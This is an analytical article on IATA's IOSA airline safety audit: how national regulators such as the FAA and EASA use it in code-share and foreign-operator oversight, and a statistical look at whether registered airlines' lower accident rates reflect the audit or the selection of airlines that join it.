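IATA's fact sheet says that all its members are registered. A March 2026 report in the Cyprus Mail limits this claim to members "capable of being IOSA-audited". IATA runs a separate assessment, mainly for airlines whose aircraft weigh less than 5,700 kilograms at take-off, and 13 airlines had passed it by April 2026.

Non-members made up 29 per cent of the registry in June 2008 and 21 per cent in May 2026. Their number has fallen since 2023 while the number of members has risen, possibly because some joined IATA after meeting its main requirement, the audit. The 94 remaining non-members must take the audit for reasons other than keeping IATA membership. Some presumably want code-share partners, and others fly for countries whose governments require the audit.

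## How national regulators use the audit

IATA designed the audit to spare airlines repeated checks, but it could not reduce a government's own checks without that government's agreement. In 2026 IATA named the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China among the authorities that use IOSA in their oversight. Some regulators use the audit's results as extra information, and some treat a registered airline as a lower risk. Several accept the audit as proof that an airline has checked its code-share partner. A few governments have required their own airlines to pass it.

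### Extra information

At the 2010 hearing on code-sharing, Deborah Hersman, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, asked whether aviation authorities routinely requested and received IOSA reports. The board investigates US accidents, and in one crash it had investigated, the airline's FAA inspector had no copy of its audit report. According to Rosenkrans, speakers replied that regulators typically did not ask. John Duncan, an FAA manager, said that inspectors' knowledge of an airline's audit varied by carrier. Much depended on the airline's relationship with the FAA office that supervised it. The FAA gave these inspectors no training or guidance on how IOSA related to their duties.

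The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Duncan encouraged US airlines to use the audit. The FAA also made practical allowances for it. When outside firms still did the auditing, an airline that wanted the auditors to observe its flights applied to the FAA with the dates and proof that IATA had accredited the firm.

Regulators have also had access to pooled results. In September 2010 IATA signed a memorandum on sharing safety information with ICAO, the US Department of Transportation and the European Commission. IATA contributed audit data from 345 airlines, with the names removed. A regulator can use such data to see which standards airlines often fail, and so where to direct its attention, but not which airlines failed them.

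Britain has gone a little further in taking the audit into account. In 2003 British Airways said it would not apply for an IOSA audit, partly because its regulator would not inspect it any less in return. Learmount called the decision a blow to the program's credibility. Under guidance now in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *AMC1 ARO.GEN.305(b);(d);(d1) Oversight programme*, staff planning the oversight of an airline should consider whether it follows relevant industry standards, along with factors such as how many subcontractors it has. British Airways could now expect the CAA to take its registration into account, but the guidance does not promise fewer inspections.

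### A better score in Europe

Foreign airlines that want to fly to the European Union need a safety authorisation from EASA as well as their home state's certificate. One authorisation covers 31 countries, the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. EASA first judges how much confidence it can have in the airline. If its confidence is high, it only reviews questionnaires and supporting documents. If it has less confidence, or has little credible data on the airline or its home state, it investigates further and may call the airline to a meeting in Cologne or send a team to the airline's headquarters.

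An IOSA registration can help an airline at the start of EASA's assessment of third-country operators (TCOs), which are non-EU airlines. According to EASA's *Are there recognised industry standards or third-party audit programmes*, last updated in 2016, following an industry standard "may result in a certain bonus rating" if the standard covers the relevant areas and there are no safety concerns. EASA does not give the size of the bonus. An industry standard "does not replace a TCO assessment performed by EASA", and the airline must still show that it meets ICAO's standards.

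IATA's fact sheet lists EASA as using IOSA "for their Third Country Operator (TCO) authorization process". This is accurate, but registration may only shorten EASA's assessment, and a reader could easily think it gets an airline into Europe. A shorter assessment should matter most to a careful airline from a state that EASA knows little about, because EASA would otherwise examine it closely. An airline with an excellent record would probably have got a quick review anyway. If EASA counts doubts about the home state as safety concerns, an airline with a weak national regulator may not get a shorter assessment.

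### Checking a code-share partner

Regulators rely on the audit more in code-shares, where they already require an airline to check its partner. The FAA was the first major regulator to accept IOSA for this purpose, on 2 July 2004. It found the audit's standards "comparable to and consistent with" its own (FAA, 2004). A US airline no longer had to audit a foreign partner that had passed an IOSA audit in the previous two years.

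The US airline could use an IOSA audit only within a code-share safety program that the FAA had accepted, and the airline still had to certify the result, so the FAA did not hand the decision to IATA. The FAA also continued to accept audits by other methods. It based its decision to accept IOSA audits on a review of the standards. It could have seen little of how auditors applied them, because the first audit had taken place only ten months earlier.

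The government's guidelines for the program now include audits of this type. Department of Transportation (2006) describes this "industry audit process" in almost the same words that IATA uses for IOSA. The US airline must identify which parts of the industry audit show that a partner meets ICAO's standards. Between audits, it must watch the partner's accident rate, finances, management turnover and the age of its aircraft. If it wants to rely on an audit more than 12 months old, it must do a desk review to confirm that the partner still complies.

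According to a footnote, the guidelines are not intended to create any rights or duties. But the department must find that a code-share is in the public interest before approving it, and it is unlikely to do so for an airline that ignores the guidelines. One airline official told GAO that this made them regulations in practice. The FAA's *Foreign Operator Lists* now cites the sixth revision, from December 2015. FAA (2025) reminds inspectors that the audit requirement applies even to partners that never fly to the United States.

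An IOSA audit is optional under these rules, but by 2010 the FAA was describing it as the normal method. *Regulatory Oversight of Code-Sharing Arrangements* (Duncan, 2010) listed two ways the agency assures the safety of foreign partners: its rating of the partner's home authority and the US airline's audit "through the IOSA process".

An EU regulation requires an EU airline to verify that a non-EU partner meets ICAO's standards before they share codes, and to keep checking afterwards. The partner's EASA authorisation is not enough. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19539*, the EU airline can audit the partner itself or rely on an outside auditor, which may mean using "industry standards such as IOSA". IATA's description of this arrangement largely agrees with EASA's.

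A code-share partner that doesn't fly to Europe doesn't need an EASA authorisation, as EASA confirmed in 2023. The code-share audit may then be the only European check on its operations. A passenger could buy a ticket from an EU airline, change planes in Asia, and fly with an airline that European regulators know mainly through an IOSA report.

National authorities in Europe apply the rule somewhat differently. Croatia's regulator, the CCAA, treats IOSA as "the default standard" in its *Guidance Material* and expects any other audit to cover at least the same ICAO standards. Britain kept the EU rule in its own law. Under the UK CAA's *AMC2 ORO.AOC.115(b) Code-share agreements*, an airline that relies on an outside auditor remains responsible for the result and should give the CAA the full audit report on request. The airline would presumably need its partner's consent to share an IOSA report,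 since the report belongs to the partner.

The UK CAA's *AMC2 ORO.GEN.205 Contracted activities* also makes independence a condition for using an outside auditor, and EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2012/016/R* (2012) asks national authorities to verify that code-share auditors meet the criteria. IATA fits this condition awkwardly, because its own members pay it to audit them. EASA evidently does not consider this disqualifying, since it names IOSA as an example of what airlines may use.

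China has a similar arrangement. IATA says the Chinese regulator has "embedded" IOSA in its advisory circular on safety audits of foreign code-share partners. That could mean either that Chinese airlines are allowed to use an IOSA report or that the regulator expects them to. The difference matters a great deal to a foreign airline that has not taken the audit.

### What GAO found in the older audits

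A month after the FAA accepted IOSA, GAO began a year-long review of the partner audits that US airlines had been doing since 2000. It drew a random sample from the 242 audit reports the FAA reviewed between February 2000 and September 2004, and analysed 149 of them. These were the airlines' own audits, so the results apply to the system that IOSA was supposed to improve.

GAO checked whether the records for each finding showed what the foreign airline had done about it, who had accepted the correction, and when. It estimated that for 68 per cent of the findings, the records lacked at least one of these details or did not show whether the problem was resolved. In 28 per cent of the reports with findings, at least one finding lacked all three.

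Foreign airlines may have corrected more than a third of their faults. A maintenance department, for example, may have recalibrated a faulty tool without anyone recording the date. The FAA relied on signed statements from the US airlines' safety directors as proof that their partners met ICAO's standards. But for most of the findings, the FAA could not have confirmed the correction from the records.

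GAO also estimated that 25 per cent of the audits had no findings. An FAA official thought this questionable, given how many requirements an airline has to meet. One contractor did 31 of the sampled audits for a single US airline, and more than half of them had no findings. The contractor said that airlines prepared for the visits and sometimes fixed problems on the spot. The FAA raised its doubts with the US airline but still cleared partners based on the contractor's audits over four years.

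FAA staff spent two to four hours reviewing each report and normally only spot-checked whether the partner had fixed the problems. In one case the FAA cleared a foreign airline that had not finished correcting dozens of findings, and many of the same faults turned up in the next audit two years later. But in the year to July 2004 the FAA sent 18 of 50 reports back to the US airlines for more work.

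GAO expected IOSA to help mainly with record-keeping. IATA's rules required auditors to record all three pieces of information and their reasons for closing each finding. GAO also thought that a common standard would make the FAA's reviews easier, and that sharing reports would leave the FAA with fewer to read.

IOSA auditors may have found more problems as well. GAO estimated 2,047 findings in the 242 older reports, about 8.5 per audit, compared with roughly 31 per audit in the early IOSA audits. Part of the gap must come from IOSA's longer checklist. The audited airlines also differed, since US carriers had presumably avoided the weakest partners.

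In 2005, IOSA auditors could leave a fault out of the report if the airline fixed it completely and permanently while they were on site. This rewarded quick repairs, but it hid from partners and regulators how often the fault occurred. The Department of Transportation's 2006 guidelines require auditors to document those findings too.

### How the FAA supervises IATA's program

GAO found the FAA poorly prepared to review IOSA audits. Five field inspectors who handled many of the reports had no training in IOSA, although six of the eight US airlines were already using its standards. The manager of the Code-Share Safety Program had moved to another job in February 2005, and the FAA had left the post empty because it did not consider the job critical. The staff had reviewed 57 reports in fiscal year 2004, which at two to four hours each is about three to six weeks of work for one person.

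After the review, the FAA began requiring the program manager to be a safety inspector trained in code-share auditing, as GAO later recorded. It also revised its reviewers' form so that they note whether the partner has closed every finding.

By 2010 the FAA was supervising IATA as well as reviewing the airlines' paperwork. John Barbagallo, the manager who described its audits of IATA, said the FAA was also "on every committee with IATA". The agency had helped develop the standards from the start, along with the Australian and Canadian regulators. Being on the committees lets it object to a weak standard before airlines use it. But the FAA then has to judge standards it helped write, which may make it less critical of them.

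The FAA's power over the program is limited. It can reject a US airline's audit of a partner, and it could stop accepting IOSA altogether, but IATA decides which airlines stay on the registry. Most of what the FAA receives is also second-hand. Michael Quiello, then in charge of safety at United Airlines, said he sent the agency a signed statement that a partner had passed, not the whole report. The guidelines do give the FAA a right to review the report, at the airline or electronically.

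Supervision of IATA matters more now than in 2010, because IATA has since taken over the auditing from the outside firms. A regulator that audits IATA is one of the few independent checks left on the quality of its airline audits.

### Governments that require the audit

A government can also make its own airlines take the audit. IATA credited Chile with being the first, on 28 March 2006, when it announced that IOSA would be a condition of certifying an airline. Egypt followed on 18 May, when it gave all its airlines until the end of the year to undergo an audit and required them to repeat it every two years. New airlines had to pass before they could get an operator certificate.

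Two days before Egypt's announcement, the Arab Civil Aviation Commission had urged its sixteen member states to do something similar. Its resolution covered foreign airlines using their airports as well as their own carriers, so it went further than EASA's bonus. But it was only a recommendation, and each state still had to adopt its own rule.

The commission's resolution suggested giving a new airline two years from the issue of its certificate to pass the audit, while Egypt's rule called for the audit before the certificate. Under IATA's present rules, auditors must visit in a week when the airline is flying, which an airline without a certificate can't normally do. If IATA had the same rule in 2006, Egypt would have needed some interim arrangement.

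It is unclear whether the Chilean and Egyptian rules are still in force. In 2010 Jim Anderson of IATA said that some states required IOSA of all their operators, but he did not name them. IATA's 2026 fact sheet gives no example of a national mandate, although a mandate would be better evidence of official trust than anything on its list. The omission may mean that few mandates remain, but IATA does not present the list as complete. The fact sheet does not mention Chile, and it mentions Egypt only as a country with which IATA has a memorandum.

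A mandate gives IATA's decisions much greater consequences. An airline that drops off the registry in the United States or Europe may lose code-share partners, but it keeps its licence. Where registration is a condition of the licence, the government has to decide whether to ground an airline because IATA's staff did not accept a correction in time, and it may not have read the audit report.

### Memoranda and the ICAO Assembly

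IATA lists memoranda of understanding with 31 aviation authorities, including those of Germany, Singapore, Australia, Mozambique, Iran and Moldova. According to IATA, the memoranda are meant to "acknowledge the benefits of IOSA". An authority can acknowledge those benefits without accepting the audit in place of its own inspections, requiring any airline to undergo it, or reducing its oversight of airlines that pass. To give the audit any effect on a particular airline, the authority needs its own rule or policy. An authority that has signed a memorandum still needs the airline's consent to read an audit report.

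The list is therefore a poor guide to how much a regulator relies on IOSA. China has signed a memorandum, but the circular on code-share audits is what affects airlines. The FAA and Chile are not on the list, although the FAA has relied on the audit for longer than any other major regulator.

Some memoranda may concern safety cooperation in general. IATA has signed one with Somalia's transport ministry "to strengthen collaboration on aviation safety", and Somalia is not among the 31 either. ICAO had never audited Somalia by the end of 2024, so the country may gain more from IATA's advice than from formal use of IOSA.

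IATA also says that the ICAO Assembly, in which all member states can take part, recognised IOSA at its 35th session in 2004 and its 38th in 2013 for what IATA calls the audit's "global safety benefits". In 2004 the audit was barely a year old and had produced few results to judge. The Assembly's recognition helps IATA when it asks a government to rely on the audit, but it does not change any state's law.

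## Three views of what the audit contributes

Regulators have written the audit into their rules without agreeing on what it adds. IATA, ICAO and many airline safety managers believe it adds to state oversight and makes flying safer. A sceptic could argue that the airlines on its registry were already safe before they were audited. Some accident investigators have worried that governments might rely on the audit instead of doing their own checks.

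Much of this came up at a two-day symposium on code-sharing that the National Transportation Safety Board held in Washington in 2010. By then, regional airlines were flying more than half of scheduled flights in the United States, many of them under a larger carrier's name. In *Closing Statement*, the board's chair, Hersman (2010), suggested that "name-sharing" would be a better term, since the larger airline lends out its reputation.

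### An addition to state oversight

In 2006 IATA told the world's aviation authorities that its audits of airlines were "fully complementary" to ICAO's audits of states. An authority that reads its airlines' reports could send its few inspectors to an airline with forty maintenance findings and spend less time on one with two. According to IATA, at least two states were already using audit data to help decide whether to admit foreign airlines. In 2023 IATA called on regulators to build the audit into their own oversight programmes, and it made the case again to ICAO's Assembly in 2025 in *Industry Assessment Programs*.

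ICAO accepts the argument up to a point. Its *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025), which sets safety goals for 2026 to 2028, makes wider use of industry evaluation programmes one of its six goals. The plan lists IOSA among seven programmes that ICAO recognises, and says they have a "positive effect on operational safety" but "do not replace the need for safety oversight by States". ICAO's Assembly endorsed the plan in October 2025, according to ICAO (2025). But the plan addresses this goal to industry, and ICAO will measure progress by counting the companies that take part. The plan does not ask any state to accept an IOSA report in place of an inspection.

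Airline safety managers at the symposium defended the audit mainly as a supplement to laws that had fallen behind. Rosenkrans reported that Mark Lennon of British Airways said the regulatory structure "was built at a different time with a different approach". Paul Morell, who was in charge of safety at US Airways, called IOSA "nimble". According to his *Airline Perspective of IOSA*, US Airways audited itself against the requirements of the FAA, the Department of Defense and IATA, so at that airline, at least, IOSA added to the government's rules without replacing any.

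The audit also covers work that many regulators do not. Ground handling is the clearest example, and dispatch is another. John Barbagallo of the FAA said that IOSA requires current best practice in planning and following flights, which some national regulations do not. Michael Quiello of United Airlines pointed to programmes that airlines run voluntarily, such as analysing recorded flight data, collecting staff reports of their own mistakes, and putting observers on ordinary flights. IOSA makes these part of a common level of practice.

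The common level matters to airlines with partners in many countries. A carrier in Nairobi and one in Oslo answer to different authorities, but IATA's auditors use the same manual for both. Lennon valued the manual's "auditable" wording, because government rules vary between countries and can be vague. When the FAA accepted the audit, IATA quoted Marion Blakey, who headed the agency in 2004, as calling it a step toward "a single international set of audit standards".

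Finally, an airline that fails the audit can lose business. United required every partner that flew in its colours to be registered. Barbagallo, discussing the FAA's country ratings, thought that large economic gains and losses were usually the strongest incentive to comply with safety standards, and the same reasoning applies to the registry. A partner can withdraw its flight code from an airline in any country, whereas an authority can withdraw a certificate only from an airline it licenses.

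### When private and public oversight reinforce each other

*The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, a case study in the journal *Policy and Society*, offers a theory of when this arrangement works. It examines two IATA programmes, the audit and STEADES, a pool of incident reports that airlines send in with the names removed. Some scholars of private regulation think that private and public authority compete, so that one shrinks as the other grows. Others think private schemes work only when backed by a government with real enforcement powers, which one of them called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

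According to the case study, the two kinds of oversight reinforce each other when industry and government want the same thing. Airlines want to avoid crashes as much as regulators do, because a crash at one carrier can frighten passengers away from the rest. Understaffed regulators also benefit from information that others gather. Where a public oversight system already exists, the case study predicts that a successful private programme will feed into it. Where none exists, politicians may feel pressure to set up a public version, which could then undermine the private one, an effect the case study calls "reverse crowding-out".

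The case study's example of reverse crowding-out is STEADES, which received over 160,000 reports from 177 airlines in 2013. The European Parliament then adopted a law directing EASA to run a similar system, partly because regulators lacked full access to what airlines and their staff were reporting. IATA objected that people would report less if regulators could see the reports. The case study attributes the lack of a similar rival to IOSA to the fact that IOSA replaced redundant government audits, but most of the audits it replaced were ones that airlines carried out on each other.

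The audit's history only partly fits the theory. The case study finds mixed support for its proposal that governments recognise a private programme once many firms have joined. The FAA accepted IOSA in July 2004, a year in which IATA completed only 39 audits. The case study also says that IATA made the audit compulsory because of ICAO's 2006 guidance on safety management, but IATA's board had decided this in December 2005. The case study is also wrong that ICAO requires an IOSA audit, since ICAO's plan only encourages airlines to take one. Official endorsement probably did less for the audit's growth than the threat of expulsion did.

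The idea about scarce resources is the most useful part of the theory, but it could also support the opposite conclusion. An authority with ten inspectors might use audit reports to direct them better, or it might decide that ten are enough because IATA's auditors visit every two years. The case study doesn't show which is more likely, because it mainly covers the FAA and EASA. The FAA had some 5,000 inspectors in 2010, and the question is most pressing for authorities with only a few.

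### A mark of airlines that were already safe

IATA reports a much lower accident rate for registered airlines than for others. This gap could be a selection effect, caused by which airlines join the registry rather than by the audit. Nobody prominent seems to have argued this at length about IOSA. The view is mainly inferred from economic research on airline safety that largely addressed other questions.

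*Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) reviewed that research. One of the most persistent findings is that developing countries have much poorer safety records. Among the major airlines of the developed world, records had varied little in the previous decade. If established carriers from well-regulated countries operate most of the registered airlines' flights, the registered airlines' accident rate will be low with or without the audit.

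Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the audit does nothing at all. Airlines from well-regulated countries have one accident per million flights, and airlines from elsewhere have four. Suppose also that the first group operates 90 per cent of the flights by registered airlines but only 40 per cent of the flights by unregistered ones. The averages are then

registered: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 accidents per million flights

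unregistered: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 accidents per million flights

Registered airlines look more than twice as safe, although the auditors have changed nothing.

The evidence that richer airlines are safer is less consistent. Oster and colleagues review a 1986 study that found no significant link between profits and safety, and a 1990 study that linked higher profits to fewer accidents, but only among small and medium-sized airlines. Among the smallest Canadian carriers, higher profits went with more accidents, apparently because the carriers that spent more on maintenance earned less and crashed less. Airlines with better bond ratings had better safety records, but the study that found this could not show that financial strength was the cause.

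Money may therefore matter mainly for small carriers, which are also the most likely to stay off the registry. AirlineRatings, a consumer website, says that small regional airlines generally skip the audit because of its cost and the cost of the changes it would require. Quiello said that United looked for registration in partners flying under their own names, but that some could not register because of the equipment on their aircraft.

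One of the better arguments for this view comes from IATA. While its working groups were drafting the standards, its officials often repeated that "every well managed airline would meet the IOSA standards". If they were right, an airline that passes was probably well managed already. The membership rule may also have improved IATA's record a little by removing weak airlines rather than improving them.

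The registry would still be useful as a marker of airlines with high standards. The Flight Safety Foundation has noted that numerous airlines voluntarily exceed the standards their regulators enforce, and a partner abroad needs some way to find them. A 2012 study in the same review found that airlines rarely compete on safety, because they have trouble communicating it and passengers won't pay extra for something they can't perceive. But a rise in public concern can make registration worth having. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American Eagle, a US regional carrier, thought registration unnecessary until news stories questioned the safety of regional airlines, though its aircraft were presumably no safer when it changed its mind.

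The main objection to this view is that airlines do make changes in order to pass, since they cannot join the registry with open findings. AirlineRatings' remark about the cost of changes also suggests this. Defenders of the marker view must argue that most of these changes made little difference to the chance of a crash. That is possible, since some findings are trivial, but it needs evidence.

### A stand-in for the regulator

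Hersman used her questions to the airlines' representatives to raise the possibility that the audit was doing the government's job. "Why do we need the IOSA audits? Why isn't the regulatory standard sufficient?" she asked, and wondered whether the regulatory structure was not nimble enough. The board's questioners also asked whether IATA shared their concern that a private programme running parallel to government oversight could keep safety problems from officials if airlines released their reports only to partners. The concern arose from the 2009 crash of a flight by Colgan Air, the registered airline whose inspector had not had its audit report.

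Jim Anderson replied for IATA that IOSA "was never meant to be 'pseudo-regulatory'". He said its standards were voluntary and that it was "nothing more than a tool" to complement what the regulator does by law. This is a fair account of what IATA intended, but governments decide how to use the audit, and Anderson also said that some states used it when approving operator certificates. If an airline must meet a standard to get or keep its licence, the standard is regulatory.

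The argument is clearest for a country with a weak authority, whose government ICAO and foreign regulators are pressing to improve. Hiring inspectors costs money every year, and good inspectors may ground the national airline. Requiring an IOSA audit costs the government almost nothing, because the airlines pay, and the minister can point to their place on an internationally recognised list. But the authority sees the report only if the airline agrees, and its own staff get no practice at finding faults. The government has put off improving its own oversight, and may do so again with each audit, every two years.

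The audit would also leave some of the largest gaps open. According to ICAO's plan, the shortage of qualified staff is mainly among accident investigators and aerodrome inspectors, and IOSA auditors do neither job. The plan also puts little pressure on the weakest states. ICAO has dropped its targets for overall effective implementation because high scores with short deadlines discouraged states that could not reach them. It now wants at least 70 per cent of states to give their authorities enough money by 2028, but 70 per cent was already the world average when ICAO chose the figure.

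Strong regulators face a milder version of the charge. As Duncan explained, the FAA relied partly on IOSA for assurance about foreign partners. United sent the FAA only a signed statement of the audit result. Lennon said British Airways might judge a partner entirely on its registration and the two airlines' dealings with each other, and might never audit it. Where airlines and regulators both work this way, the regulator relies on the airline and the airline relies on the registry. Apart from the partner's home authority, the only people who have inspected the partner are auditors whose work the partner paid for.

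Defenders of the audit reply that a regulator or airline can rely on IOSA and still do its own checks. The FAA audited IATA, United did its own audits of partners in the years between IOSA visits, and British Airways reviewed how its partners had closed their findings. These checks cost money, though, and the audit's main commercial attraction was that airlines could do less checking.

### Where the views part

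These views can overlap. An audit could make airlines safer and also weaken the authorities that oversee them, or it could identify airlines that are already safe and do no harm. The disagreement is about two questions of fact.

One view is that the audit itself lowers accident rates. If it does, an airline's record should improve after it joins, probably most where the home authority is weak and the auditors have more to find. If registration only identifies airlines that were already safer, the gap between registered and unregistered airlines should exist before they join, and most of it should disappear in a comparison of airlines of similar size from similar countries.

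The other question is whether the audit displaces state oversight. If it does, we would expect authorities that rely on IOSA to hire inspectors more slowly and know less about their own airlines than comparable authorities that do not. If IATA is right, we would expect them to request the audit reports and send their inspectors where the audits found problems.

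## Does the audit lower accident rates?

IATA publishes separate accident rates for airlines on its registry and for the rest, and the registered airlines have had the lower rate every year since 2005. In 2023, on the audit's twentieth anniversary, Nick Careen, IATA's senior vice president for safety, said IOSA had made "a major contribution to improving safety". The gap is too large to be luck, but IATA's averages don't show how much of it comes from safer airlines being more likely to join.

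The table gives accidents of every severity per million sectors.

| Period | Registered airlines | Unregistered airlines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2005, as published in 2023 | 1.40 | 3.49 | 2.5 |
| 2022, as published in 2023 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 4.0 |
| 2023, as first published | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 2024, as first published | 0.92 | 1.70 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 |
| 2021 to 2025 | 0.92 | 2.40 | 2.6 |

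The top two rows come from the anniversary statement. The rest come from IATA's *2023 Full Year Accident Update* (2024), *2024 Full Year Accident Update* (2025) and *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).

### How firm the figures are

IATA compiles all of these numbers. It decides which events count as accidents, which airline each one belongs to and how many flights each group made, and it takes most of its flight counts from OAG, a company that sells airline schedule data. Because IATA also sells the audit, there is reason to treat its figures with care, though its revisions so far have not made the registered airlines look safer. IATA first counted 30 accidents in 2023, 19 of them at registered airlines. A year later it counted 42, with 27 at registered airlines, and their accident rate for 2023 rose from 0.69 to 0.95.

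IATA also revised its 2024 figures, raising the number of accidents from 46 to 54 and cutting the number of flights from 40.6 million to 37.9 million, partly because it had changed its definition of an accident and partly because it had better data. The registered airlines' rate rose from 0.92 to 1.09 accidents per million flights. The revised totals imply a rate of about 2.4 for unregistered airlines, up from 1.70, so the ratio between the groups grew from 1.8 to about 2.2. Differences between one year's press release and the next therefore partly reflect changes in method.

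The definition of an accident may bias the comparison in favour of registered airlines. An event counts if someone dies, if the aircraft is a write-off, or if serious structural damage costs more than $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. IATA notes that it has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so less severe damage now qualifies. For a freighter worth $500,000, the threshold is only $50,000. Such low thresholds should raise the accident count for operators of old, cheap aircraft, most of whom are not on the registry.

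Missing reports bias the comparison the other way. Authorities had completed final reports on only 19 per cent of the African accidents between 2019 and 2023, compared with 78 per cent in North America. IATA's 2024 accident list includes a crash whose operator is given as "Unknown". IATA may never learn of a small cargo aircraft that runs off a dirt strip and hurts nobody, and its operator is unlikely to be a registered airline. The size of either bias is unknown.

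### Could the gap be chance?

For 2025, IATA gives 30 accidents at registered airlines and 21 at the others. Dividing by the rates recovers the number of flights:

registered: 30 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 30.6 million sectors

unregistered: 21 ÷ 2.55 ≈ 8.2 million sectors

The two add up to 38.8 million, close to IATA's total of 38.7 million. The difference is rounding.

An unregistered airline was therefore 2.6 times as likely to have an accident on any given flight. Counts this small vary a good deal from year to year even when nothing about the airlines has changed. If accidents are independent chance events, a rough 95 per cent range for the ratio is

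2.6 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/21)) = 1.5 to 4.5

The low end of the range is well above 1, and the gap has been in the same direction for twenty-one consecutive years, so something other than chance separates the two groups. The range also means that a ratio of 4.0 one year and 1.6 the next is weak evidence of a real change.

### Members and other registered airlines

All registered airlines take the same audit, so if the audit were the main reason for their low accident rate, IATA members and non-members on the registry should have similar rates.

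In 2025, registered airlines outside IATA had a much higher accident rate than IATA members. Members had 21 accidents at a rate of 0.72 per million sectors, which implies about 29.2 million sectors. All registered airlines together had 30 accidents at a rate of 0.98, which implies about 30.6 million. Subtracting the members leaves 9 accidents on roughly 1.4 million sectors for registered non-members. This estimate is imprecise because it is a small difference between two large numbers, both calculated from rates rounded to two decimals. Allowing for that rounding, registered non-members could have flown anywhere from 1.1 to 1.8 million sectors, with 5 to 8 accidents per million.

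The figures for non-members give a more precise estimate. Non-members had 30 accidents at a rate of 3.09 per million sectors, which implies 9.7 million sectors. Unregistered airlines, which had never taken the audit or had dropped out of it, flew 8.2 million of those. That leaves about 1.5 million for registered non-members, and rounding barely changes this figure. Their accident rate is then about 6 per million sectors, more than double that of unregistered airlines.

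Nine accidents are too few to support such a strange conclusion, and the result doesn't recur in other years. The same calculation on the revised 2024 figures gives 1 accident in about 1.4 million sectors, or 0.7 per million, which is lower than the members' 1.11. It seems unlikely that about a hundred airlines became eight times as dangerous in a year.

North America probably explains much of the jump. IATA lists 16 accidents there in 2025. Its published rates for the region, per million sectors, are 1.68 overall, 0.99 for members and 5.54 for non-members. These rates are consistent only if non-members had eight of the 16 accidents, over about 1.4 million sectors. The eight appear to be three at Frontier, two at Endeavor Air, and one each at PSA Airlines, Air Canada Rouge and Breeze. Endeavor belongs to Delta, PSA to American Airlines' parent company and Rouge to Air Canada, so passengers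 mostly know them by the larger carrier's name. IATA marked which operators were registered in 2023 but did not do so for 2025, though airlines that fly under a large carrier's name often have to be registered.

The flight counts also look odd. In the 2024 update, North American non-members flew 2.9 million sectors. In 2025 they apparently flew half as many, while members flew about a million more. Some carriers may have joined IATA, or the newer data may count some affiliates' flights under the parent airline but their accidents under the affiliate, which would make the non-members' rate too high and the members' rate too low.

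A longer run of years is more useful. The data behind the 2024 update list flights and accidents by registry status and by IATA membership, so subtracting members from registered airlines gives separate figures for members and non-members on the registry.

| Years | IATA members | Registered non-members | Unregistered airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | 1.45 | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| 2011–2015 | 1.11 | 2.64 | 3.54 |
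| 2016–2019 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 1.97 |
| 2020–2024 | 0.81 | 1.96 | 2.21 |
| 2025 | 0.72 | about 6 | 2.55 |

From 2011 to 2024, members had 0.95 accidents per million sectors, registered non-members had 2.0, and unregistered airlines had 2.6. The rate for registered non-members is based on 136 accidents, so it is much more reliable than the one for 2025.

The subtraction assumes that every member is registered, but a few were not. Ural Airlines, a Russian member, was off the registry when it landed an Airbus away from an airport in September 2023. In the first-published figures for that year, members had 20 accidents and registered airlines had 19, so the subtraction gives registered non-members minus one accident. Such cases should matter little over fourteen years. They also can't explain the 2025 rate of 6. Lowering it to the unregistered airlines' 2.55 would require adding two million sectors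 flown by unregistered members, more than all the airlines in the former Soviet states flew that year.

Members had half the accident rate of other airlines that passed the audit, so the audit cannot explain that part of the gap. That difference must come from members being mostly large, established carriers, many of them national airlines with jets, long routes and money. The audit can explain at most the drop from 2.6 to 2.0, a ratio of about 1.3 with a rough range of 1.1 to 1.6. Selection may account for some of that drop too, since non-members choose whether to take the audit and badly run airlines are less likely to try.

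If the audit did account for the whole difference in accident rates between registered non-members and unregistered airlines, it would still be worth having. Unregistered airlines had 407 accidents in those fourteen years, and would have had about 100 fewer at the registered non-members' rate. The comparison may also understate the audit's effect, because the unregistered group includes some very safe airlines that don't need it. Ryanair, which IATA's 2023 list shows as neither a member nor registered, operates a great many flights and has an excellent record. Without carriers like it, the unregistered rate would be higher.

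### Region and regulator

Airlines in Africa have several times the accident rate of airlines in Europe, whether or not they are registered, so a fair comparison has to be between registered and unregistered airlines in the same region. The data behind the 2024 update allow this for 2019 to 2023.

| Region of the airline | Registered: accidents | Registered: rate | Unregistered: accidents | Unregistered: rate |
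|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3.14 | 25 | 11.80 |
| Former Soviet states | 5 | 1.43 | 12 | 6.87 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 | 0.89 | 15 | 4.78 |
| Asia-Pacific | 16 | 0.80 | 12 | 1.53 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5 | 0.79 | 2 | 1.48 |
| North America | 38 | 1.11 | 17 | 1.40 |
| North Asia | 3 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Europe | 18 | 0.81 | 5 | 0.44 |

Worldwide, unregistered airlines had 2.45 times the accident rate of registered ones in this period. If registered airlines had flown the unregistered airlines' 43.5 million sectors, with the same regional mix and their own accident rate in each region, they would have had about 42 accidents. The unregistered airlines had 89, or 2.1 times as many. Region therefore explains some of the gap, but less than one might expect from the invented example in the discussion of selection effects.

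The gap varies widely by region, though. In Africa, Latin America and the former Soviet states combined, unregistered airlines had 7.4 accidents per million sectors and registered airlines had 1.4. In the other five regions the rates were 1.0 and 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Europe the unregistered airlines had the lower rate, but they had only five accidents.

If the audit works, the gap in accident rates between audited and unaudited airlines should be wider where governments inspect badly, because auditors should find more to fix there. Selection would also produce a wider gap. European authorities ground bad airlines, so the ones that skip the audit are still decent. In a country with a weak authority, good and terrible airlines both keep flying, and only the good ones can pass the audit.

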